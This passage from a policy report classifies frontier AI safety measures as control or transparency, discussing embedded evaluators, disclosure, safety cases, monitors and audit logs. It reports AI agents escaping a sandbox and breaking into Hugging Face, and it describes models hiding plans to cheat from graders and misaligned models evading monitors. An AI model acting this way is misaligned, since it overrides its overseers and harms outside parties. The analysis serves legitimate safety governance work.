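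Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's access is similar, but METR can only publish and persuade, whereas bank inspectors work for an authority that can give orders.

OpenAI's agreements with four organisations are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, quotes the terms for Apollo Research in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses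 to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The restriction on employee discussions could matter a great deal, because employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something that the documents do not show. An evaluator will struggle to confirm such information without the company.

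### Disclosing internal deployment

Much of the AI that embedded evaluators examine is used internally by the company. Outsiders can test a public model but have little chance of discovering a problem with one that only employees can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of questions that developers should answer about internal use.

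They define an internally deployed model by the work it does. It carries out "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. A model that does this work counts even if the public can use it too, because the danger comes from what it can affect inside the company. The questions fall into four categories:

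| Category | Example items | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones; their scores on tests of AI research; their share of the computing power that runs models internally | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how far an internal accident might spread | Rivals learn the company's methods, and the public may object to them |
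| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards; how the models score on tests for misaligned behaviour | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers learn how to avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how it plans to respond to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether the company has prepared for serious threats | The company may look bad, or excuse weak practices by pointing to weaker rivals |

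Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering everything would be a burden, so they choose four items to start with: the behaviours that the developer monitors and how it would respond to them, the main differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards on the internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. They suggest that the last item might go only to regulators, because it could expose gaps in oversight.

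They prefer a separate periodic report to an extra chapter in the system card. A system card comes out with a new product, while internal models change continuously and may do important work unconnected to any release. The developer would report whenever its use of AI changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Nobody has settled what counts as a significant change. They cite a proposal to require a new report when something invalidates the developer's previous safety case. Such changes may be frequent, though, and companies might rush the reports.

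The scheme's largest weakness is verification. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead because their written statements could later count against them. That deterrent works only if the truth comes out, which is less likely for a model used internally than for one with millions of users. The scheme therefore depends on evaluators and employees to check what the developer writes.

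### From information to lower risk

A disclosure can reduce risk through its readers only if the information is true, reasonably complete, and reaches someone who can judge it. That person must then act in a way that changes what the developer does. For example, a regulator might order the developer to fix a monitor, or a large customer might refuse to renew its contract until the developer has fixed it.

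This is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has 100 serious safety problems, each contributing equally to the risk, and publishes a report that covers 80% of them. Competent people correctly judge half of those 80, which leaves 40. They act on 40% of the 40, or 16 problems, and each action halves the risk from the problem it addresses. The total risk falls by

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8%.

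A perfectly complete report would raise the risk reduction only to 10%. If competent people judged every problem in the original report, the reduction would be 16%. If they instead acted on every problem they now judge correctly, it would be 20%. In this example, money for a regulator's technical staff, or legal powers for them to use, would do more good than a longer report.

The assumption that every problem is equally risky probably overstates how much the report reduces risk, because developers have the most reason to leave out their worst problems. If the omitted 20% of problems accounted for half of the total risk, the reduction would be 5% instead of 8%. The steps also affect one another, since even an expert can't judge a vague report well.

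Disclosure can reduce risk much more directly when the recipient is skilled and the developer wants to fix the problem. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies access to unreleased versions of their classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards without needing a public report.

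Disclosure can also change a developer's behaviour before anyone reads what is disclosed. A company that reports how much of a model's activity it monitors must first find out, and may learn that it monitors less than its managers assumed. People also tend to work more carefully when they expect an inspection. Charnock and colleagues cite research on employees who performed better when they anticipated an audit.

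A written claim can also have legal consequences. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, not just by what was common. In a 1932 case, a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver, even though operators commonly went without one. Voluntary safety standards can likewise influence a court's judgment. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers have an interest in keeping good records, because these can protect a careful company by showing that it took reasonable steps.

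If writing the report led the developer to make changes that cut the risk by 5%, and readers' actions then cut the remaining risk by 8%, the total reduction would be 12.6% (1 − 0.95 × 0.92). But the direct effect on the developer can also increase risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that must publish what it finds may decide not to look too closely. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge let safety problems persist despite formal compliance. Requiring a company to run particular tests would leave less room for this than requiring it to report whatever it already knows.

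### The costs of disclosure and the case for tiers

Disclosure can help attackers, and the danger depends on what kind of safety measure the developer describes. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment methods from safeguards that catch particular violations. An account of how a company trains its model to be honest is usually of little use to an attacker, but an exact description of what a monitor looks for could help a criminal avoid detection. A misaligned model might also be able to use that description.

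Disclosure can also give away trade secrets, such as where a developer uses AI in its training process. And it may push rivals to speed up. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to automated research, its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

The usual reply is tiered disclosure, in which the public gets a summary and regulators and evaluators get the details under a duty of confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues think this would handle most of the risks. They add that a developer can delay publishing some facts, or give approximate figures for computing power instead of exact ones. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason for the company's arrangement with METR: some safety information would be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish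 their conclusions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose tiers for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, with each tier limiting how much a developer may claim. A claim gets full weight if anyone can rerun the tests behind it. If the tests are too dangerous to publish, approved reviewers can examine them in confidence, and the claim gets strong but qualified support. If even confidential review is impossible, the developer may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. This reduces the benefit of secrecy, because withholding evidence limits what a developer can claim.

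### What tiers leave unsolved

Under tiered disclosure, the public must still trust people who have seen evidence that it can't see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was at least able to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

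Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. This argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether it justifies each redaction without reading the redacted text.

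Even a summary can add to the race between AI developers. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This finding helps policymakers judge how quickly risk is growing, but it may also lead a competitor to conclude that it is falling behind. Withholding the methods makes them harder to copy but does not remove the pressure to catch up.

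A public summary may also give a different impression from the private evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate but left out most of the uncertainty. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Readers learned of the gap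 only because METR had seen both versions and was free to comment.

That makes the evaluator's independence important. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers provide it with model access and computing credits. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, has closer ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Even an evaluator without such ties has to stay on good terms with a company that can end its access.

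Even with precautions, an evaluator that holds secrets from several developers is a more attractive target than one that holds none, so the security of each developer's secrets depends partly on the evaluator. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, when they failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. To limit what an intruder or a careless employee could reveal, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

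Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the AI field can't develop standards for assessing risk if it has to rely on judgements whose basis is hidden. An auditor can verify company accounts in private because accountants have agreed on what correct accounts look like. AI researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject. A few people with private access can report their conclusions to the public, but other researchers need the evidence to judge whether the method was sound.

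## How can one tell which category a measure belongs to?

Most measures are easy to place with the working definitions. For example, cutting a model off from the internet is control, and publishing a system card is transparency. Some practices are harder to place because they both restrict a model and inform outsiders. Three tests help with these. The tests are this report's own, based on the working definitions, and are not an established standard.

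The target test classifies a measure by what it acts on. A control measure acts on the AI system or the people who use it, and a transparency measure acts on what people outside the developer know.

The secrecy test classifies a measure by whether it would reduce risk if nobody outside the developer ever heard of it. A filter that blocks requests for attack code can work without anyone outside knowing it exists, so it is a control measure. A notice to a regulator is a transparency measure because it can reduce risk only by informing someone outside the developer.

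The actor test classifies a measure by who must act for it to work. A control measure usually needs only the developer's own staff and software. A transparency measure normally needs someone outside the developer, such as a regulator, a customer or another developer, to use the information.

The target test follows from the definitions, so it decides the category when the tests disagree. The secrecy and actor tests show what a measure depends on, and therefore how it could fail.

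### Ten measures at an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield trains a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and exploit them with little human help, so it exceeds the cyber capability threshold in Larkfield's safety framework. That threshold resembles Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines Critical as capability that could create unprecedented ways to cause severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

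Larkfield's containment and pauses resemble what OpenAI did in August 2026, when it thought its Astra model might have reached Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strongly, reduced standing access rights, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and kept many jobs paused until it could move them to upgraded environments. The rest of the example is invented.

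| Measure | What it acts on | Would it work in secret? | Who must act | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the model's training environment off the internet | The model | Yes | Larkfield's engineers | Control |
| Pausing jobs until their environment is secure | The model | Yes | Larkfield's managers | Control |
| Filtering out requests for attack code | The model's answers to users | Yes | Nobody, once the filter is running | Control |
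| Checking the identity of customers who want the full version | Users | Yes, though applicants must know of the check | Larkfield's staff and the applicants | Control |
| Monitoring the model and stopping harmful actions | The model | Yes | Larkfield's on-call staff | Control |
| Telling a regulator that the model has reached the threshold | The regulator's knowledge | No | The regulator | Transparency |
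| Publishing a system card | Public knowledge | Only if writing it leads Larkfield to fix something | Customers, researchers and regulators | Transparency |
| Warning a company that the model has broken into its server | That company's knowledge | No | The affected company | Transparency |
| Testing how well the model can hack | Larkfield's own knowledge | Yes, if Larkfield acts on the result | Larkfield, or outsiders if it publishes | Neither alone, but it supports both |
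| Having an external evaluator test the safeguards | The evaluator's knowledge, then perhaps the safeguards | Partly | The evaluator and Larkfield | Both |

### Monitoring and reporting what it finds

Larkfield's monitor raises an alert because the model is probing a supplier's network, and an engineer stops the job. Larkfield then tells the supplier, which searches its own machines for damage. Stopping the job is control and telling the supplier is transparency, although both rely on the same alert. Telling the supplier can reduce the risk that remains after the job has stopped, because the supplier might find a stolen password that Larkfield's engineer could not have seen.

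OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, after new kinds of failure, the company paused internal use of its model for long tasks and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. These control measures could reduce risk without any outsider knowing about them. The transparency measure came later, when OpenAI published its account on 20 July and other developers could look for the same failures in their own models.

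Monitoring is a control measure, though it can sound like transparency because it makes a model's activity visible. It shows that activity to the developer, and outsiders learn nothing until the developer reports what it has found.

### Capability evaluations

Larkfield's hacking test doesn't restrict the model, and outsiders learn nothing from it until someone shares the score. It therefore belongs to neither category under the target test. It is part of the analysis stage of risk management, which comes before anyone decides what to do about a risk. The secrecy and actor tests point towards control, because Larkfield could use a private score to strengthen its own safeguards.

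OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* and the UK government both describe this internal use, in which results inform decisions about training, deployment and safeguards.

Suppose Larkfield requires identity checks for any model that scores above 60% on the hacking test, and the new model scores 72%. The score triggers a control measure. If Larkfield also publishes the score, a regulator can ask whether the identity checks are in place. But an evaluation should not count as a safeguard by itself, because a developer that runs many evaluations but changes nothing and publishes nothing has not reduced any risk.

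Larkfield also needs a score it can trust for its own rule, while outsiders need one they can check and compare. This difference in standards matters for a recent OpenAI proposal. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations.

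OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI could still use perplexity to decide when to tighten its own safeguards, but an industry-wide threshold would need a measurement that others can repeat.

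### Readable reasoning

Readable reasoning helps the developer's own monitors first. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that intends to cheat is more monitorable if it writes this in its chain of thought.

Developers may have to restrict their own training methods to keep a model's reasoning readable. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's safety guidelines of September 2026 recommend hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work. If a grader penalised the model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Larkfield's own monitors would work better even if it followed this rule in secret, so readable reasoning counts as control on all three tests.

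Monitoring a model's reasoning also serves transparency if outsiders can read the reasoning or learn how revealing it is. During its placement at OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether the models' reasoning would reveal an attempt to undermine safeguards, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Disclosure may even help developers to keep reasoning readable. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published a letter urging it to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company nevertheless agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry. If keeping that commitment put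 a developer at a disadvantage, it would want evidence that its rivals were keeping it too, which they could provide only by disclosing something about their models or training.

### Tamper-proof activity logs

OpenAI's guidelines also recommend keeping unalterable records of what AI agents do, for instance in write-once storage. According to The Indian Express, this lets investigators rely on the records, prevents staff from editing them by accident, and makes it harder for agents to hide what they did.

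Stopping a model from erasing evidence limits what it can do, so this part of the measure is control. The log's other benefits depend on who reads it. A developer can use old records to test new safeguards, as OpenAI did by replaying the activity from the Hugging Face breach through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI could not have run this test without the records, though the test was fairly easy because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system.

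Outsiders need tamper-proof logs for a different reason. If the supplier sued Larkfield over the damage to its network, the court would want to know that Larkfield had not edited the log afterwards. Larkfield's engineers might be satisfied with an ordinary log because they trust each other. The log is therefore a control measure when Larkfield uses it to improve monitoring, and a transparency measure once an outsider can use it to check Larkfield's account. Making a log tamper-proof doesn't give outsiders access to it, because the developer could still keep it private.

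### Customer identity checks and government orders

Identity checks limit who can use a model, so they count as control under the target test. The secrecy and actor tests give less clear results. Larkfield cannot check applicants without their knowledge, and it relies on them to send documents. It may also rely on another company to verify those documents.

In an identity check, applicants tell Larkfield about themselves but don't need to learn anything about the model's capabilities, Larkfield's safeguards or past incidents. The secrecy test should therefore be whether a measure would work if outsiders never received such safety information, and the actor test should be whether outsiders have to act on it. With these refinements, identity checks count as control on all three tests.

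Larkfield can also use what it learns from a check for transparency. If it bans a customer for trying to attack a hospital, it might warn other developers so they can refuse the same customer. The ban is a control measure, but the warning is a transparency measure because it reduces risk only if the other developers act on it.

The actor test can also mislead when applied to government orders. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under a US export control order. The order was a control measure because it restricted the models and would have done so even if the public had never heard of it. The actor test alone would suggest transparency, because the government rather than the company had to act.

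### External audits

OpenAI's agreements with outside organisations include both audits that mainly help the developer and audits that mainly inform the public. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs to help OpenAI find and correct problems. ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience", although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, meant to inform both the company and the public. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so that readers can judge how far to trust its findings.

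Under the target test, an audit counts as transparency once an independent evaluator learns something about the system, and as control only if the developer then changes the system. The secrecy test gives a mixed result, since an audit could lead to a useful repair even if the public never heard about it. The actor test shows why the result is mixed, because the evaluator has to find the problem but usually only the developer can fix it.

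Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluation teams and can choose which employees they speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also finds the programme much more restrictive than Altman promised. These limits probably harm transparency more than control. If evaluators can't speak to an employee who knows about a flaw, OpenAI can still ask that employee, but the public can't. The same audit could therefore be quite useful to OpenAI's engineers and still give outsiders little reason for confidence.

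Giving a government confidential access to a model is also transparency as defined here, because information reaches someone outside the developer. De Mooy describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers are to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order does not require officials to tell the public how they assess the models. If officials then persuade a developer to delay a release, the delay is control.

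### Safety cases

A safety case is the hardest practice to sort because it is a document, which suggests transparency, but its main purpose is often to decide whether work may go ahead. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe safety cases as a way both to assess a system's safety and to communicate about it. They divide a safety case into four components, which would look like this for Larkfield:

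- The scope sets out where the argument applies. Here, 300 vetted companies may use the model on Larkfield's computers.
- The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in 10 million per year.
- The argument explains why the system meets the objective. Larkfield can't argue that its model is too weak to cause serious harm, because the model has passed the threshold. It has to argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm or that the model will not use its abilities to cause it.
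- The evidence supports each step of the argument. It might include the results of attempts to escape the sandbox and to get past the filters.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. This makes it more demanding than a system card, which can list test results without explaining why they are good enough. It also requires more than following a safety framework, because the developer has to justify the framework's thresholds too.

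The developer usually writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. If the decision-maker is Larkfield's board, the whole process can be secret and still prevent a dangerous release, so the case supports control. If Larkfield sends the same document to a regulator, the case is also a transparency measure. One therefore has to know who receives a safety case to classify it with the target test.

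Writing a safety case can also reduce risk before anyone makes a decision. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) discusses Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. Studying a model in use exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Anthropic could use what it learned whether or not it published the report.

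Critics in other industries argue that safety cases can create false confidence because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A weak case could mislead Larkfield's board into approving a release and a regulator into allowing it.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

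On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier AI training, divided into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI applies them to the earlier decision of whether to start or continue reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

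The technical safeguards are control measures. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, lists alignment training, containment and monitoring. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected training job should pause automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data for another model, so that they can undo the effects.

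The operational guidelines determine who can stop a training run. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are also accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. All of this can happen inside the company, so it supports control. Auditors are also supposed to have enough access to verify the case, which would be a transparency measure if they were independent of OpenAI.

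The clearest transparency measures apply after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's guidelines call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible and for publishing an investigation's findings and the resulting improvements. Employees can ask to see the original records during the investigation, but this does not count as transparency here because the information stays inside the company. In 卜's account, the public receives the results of investigations but not the safety case, so an outsider could learn why a safeguard failed without having seen the argument for relying on it.

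Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a great improvement on existing practice, but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would affect disclosure as well as control, because a developer that reports only successful attempts will have fewer incidents to report as its containment improves. Outsiders may then conclude that the model behaves better when only the sandbox has improved.

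### Are there too many mixed cases?

A critic could fairly call the distinction between control and transparency useless if audits, logs, evaluations and safety cases all belong to both categories. This objection is strongest against a list that gives each practice only one label. Such a list might put "external audit" under transparency even if the evaluator reported only to the developer's engineers, and a reader would wrongly assume that someone outside the developer could act on the findings.

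When a practice fits both categories, one can classify each of its functions, meaning the ways it reduces risk, instead of the whole practice. An audit serves control when it leads the developer to repair a filter, and transparency when it gives a regulator grounds to demand a repair. One can check whether the developer made the repair, and separately whether the regulator received the finding and had the power to act on it. The distinction is still useful in mixed cases because one function can fail without the other. If the regulator never received the finding, the transparency function has failed, even though the repair may have worked.

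This reply weakens the distinction considerably, because it makes "control measure" and "transparency measure" shorthand for a practice's main function, and people can disagree about which function is main. It also makes counts of measures unreliable. Someone could count Larkfield's monitoring and the warning to its supplier as one measure or two, so a policy with ten control measures is not necessarily stricter than one with five.

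Some useful practices fit neither category. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, doesn't directly restrict a model or disclose anything about it, but it gives a developer a reason to restrict its models and disclose information about them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a frontier developer's policy blueprint and argues that liability for severe harms would give the other obligations consequences. However, the blueprint states liability only as a principle and leaves policymakers to turn it into a workable standard.

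Outsiders may also lack the information they need to tell which function a measure serves. Anyone can see that Larkfield has hired an evaluator, but to tell what the audit is for, they need to know who will receive the findings and what Larkfield has agreed to do about them.

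## Why sort safety practices under these two headings?

Sorting safety measures into control and transparency is useful only if it helps people see something they would otherwise miss. Five differences might justify it: the two kinds of measure fail in different ways, need different evidence, depend on different people, burden developers in different ways and call for different rules. Some of these differences are more convincing than others.

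### How control and transparency differ in practice

A control measure fails when harmful activity gets past it. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 97% of the time.

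A transparency measure fails when the information is false, incomplete or late, or when nobody acts on it. For example, developers often keep key information to themselves, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. A misleading system card and a filter that fails to stop an attack need separate fixes.

The two failures can still share a cause. If the monitor at Larkfield, the invented developer, misses an attack, Larkfield can't report it. Worse monitoring might therefore make Larkfield's incident record look better. Someone who checks the two categories separately has to remember that the evidence for one often comes from the other.

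The two categories also require different evidence. For control measures, Campos and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI propose indicators that a developer can track, such as the number of requests each month that involve a successful jailbreak, and a containment rating based on how hard it would be for various attackers to steal the model. They propose no such indicator for transparency. According to ISO 31000, as quoted in Veltsos (2018), risk information should be "factual, timely, relevant, accurate and understandable". Testing a system card against that list requires comparing it with the developer's records and finding out whether readers understood it.

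Control is still hard to prove. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Even so, a developer can learn a lot by attacking its own filter, but it can't make its own report credible by reviewing it.

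Models with published weights show most clearly that the two categories depend on different people. Once anyone can download a model, Zhang explains, the developer can no longer update its filters, withdraw access, monitor its use or shut it down. The developer loses most of its control measures but keeps all of its transparency measures, such as publishing test results and warning people about a newly discovered danger. The difference is less sharp with a closed model, since an embedded evaluator depends on the developer's staff for access.

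Control may also come to depend less on people. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Such a developer would need to check its AI overseers before it could rely on its control measures or describe them accurately to others.

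Control and transparency also burden companies differently, but this is a weaker reason for the distinction because the burdens vary just as much within each category. Control measures take computing power and time and sometimes prevent a product launch, while disclosure can reveal trade secrets and damage a company's reputation. This difference could help to predict what a company will resist. A developer that fears falling behind will dislike a waiting period, and one that fears imitation will redact its reports. The *AI Safety Report 2026* from heise online reports that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency. But cancelling a release is a far greater burden than running a filter, and some disclosures burden a company very little. The Singapore Consensus points out that Boeing and Airbus compete but work together on safety information and standards, and it expects AI developers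 to find similar areas where sharing has little downside.

The most practical reason to separate control from transparency is that they need different rules. A control rule has to define how much protection is enough for a technology that changes every few months, while a transparency rule has to define what the developer must report, to whom and by when. Campos and colleagues would halt development if a developer could not bring its safeguards up to the required threshold, but they set no comparable threshold for transparency. Separating the two also shows that governments have so far preferred transparency rules. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, finds that the few existing governance frameworks for general-purpose AI focus largely on transparency and risk assessment. Zhang adds that, for weapons and cyberattacks, governments have mostly enforced transparency and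 have seldom prescribed particular technical measures.

### The precedent in ISO 31000

Risk managers separated modifying risks from communicating about them long before they worried about frontier AI. The first edition of ISO 31000, from 2009, described organisations as deciding whether to modify a risk through treatment, and as communicating throughout the process. The 2018 edition has separate clauses for risk treatment, "communication and consultation", and "recording and reporting".

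Organisations that apply the standard describe the activities in quite different terms. DNV GL, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls treatment "the process of actively intervening to control risks". Its measures reduce either the probability or the consequences of an undesirable event. DNV GL compares these measures to barriers and warns that a new barrier can create a new hazard. Kystverket, the Norwegian Coastal Administration, advises organisations that report on a risk to consider what different audiences need, how often and by what method to report, what the reporting will cost, and whether the information is relevant to decisions, none of which would help an engineer judge a barrier.

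The match with control and transparency is only partial. ISO's communication is broader than disclosure by a developer because it includes talking to colleagues and listening to outsiders. But ISO defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision, be affected by it, or believe that they are affected, which for frontier AI would include much of the public. ISO also puts monitoring and review in a separate clause, while the working definition of a control measure includes monitoring a model. ISO's definition of a control is broad enough to include disclosure.

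ISO 31000 supports separating risk treatment from risk communication, but it does not sort every measure into one or the other. No standard appears to establish "control" and "transparency" as a pair of headings.

### Other groupings in use

Researchers have grouped AI safety measures in several other ways. The largest collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), contains 831 mitigations, which it defines as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) groups indicators of how well countries have prepared. The table compares these two with the groupings by Campos and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report 2026 and the Singapore Consensus.

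| Grouping | What it sorts | Where most control measures go | Where most transparency measures go |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Mitigations, in four categories | Technical and security controls; operational process controls | Transparency and accountability controls |
| Campos and colleagues | Risk management, in four components | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, as Zhang summarises it | Risk management, in four components | Risk mitigation | Risk governance |
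| Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues | Technical research, in four areas | Control; development of trustworthy systems | No single area |
| World Internet Conference | National readiness, in six dimensions | Technical safety and evaluation | Verification and compliance |

The MIT team took its 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It tried sorting them by stage of risk management, by stage of the AI system's life cycle, by who acts, by the risk they address, and by whether they target technology or human behaviour. It settled on a mixture of the life-cycle and technology-or-behaviour approaches, but thought the others could also be useful. The final draft has 23 subcategories and left only 16 mitigations unclassified. AI assistants helped extract the mitigations but missed some and invented others, so people checked the entries against the documents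 and reviewed every classification.

All four MIT categories have "controls" in their names, so a published model card counts as a control in MIT's vocabulary. The difference is more in naming than in substance, because MIT still keeps disclosure in its own category. The fourth category, "governance and oversight controls", covers matters such as board structure and whistleblower protection.

The detailed list, *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, often divides practices the same way as the working definitions. It classes incident response, such as an emergency shutdown, as an operational process and incident reporting as transparency. Audits are again hard to place, because third-party audits appear under testing but giving outsiders the access they need to conduct them appears under transparency. Safety cases are listed only among disclosures, although they can also support control.

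The MIT counts are not a measure of importance. Operational process controls account for 295 of the 831 mitigations, about 35%, and the subcategory of risk disclosure for only 44, about 5%. The team warns that frequency doesn't necessarily reflect how important a measure is or how many organisations use it, and that where it drew category boundaries affects the totals.

Campos and colleagues rank transparency lower in their framework, as one of six parts of risk governance, alongside decision-making, expert advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, and audit. They still consider it essential, because without it the public and regulators could not judge whether a company manages risk adequately. Placing transparency under governance shows who must decide what to publish, but readers may mistake disclosure for an administrative task that follows the real safety work.

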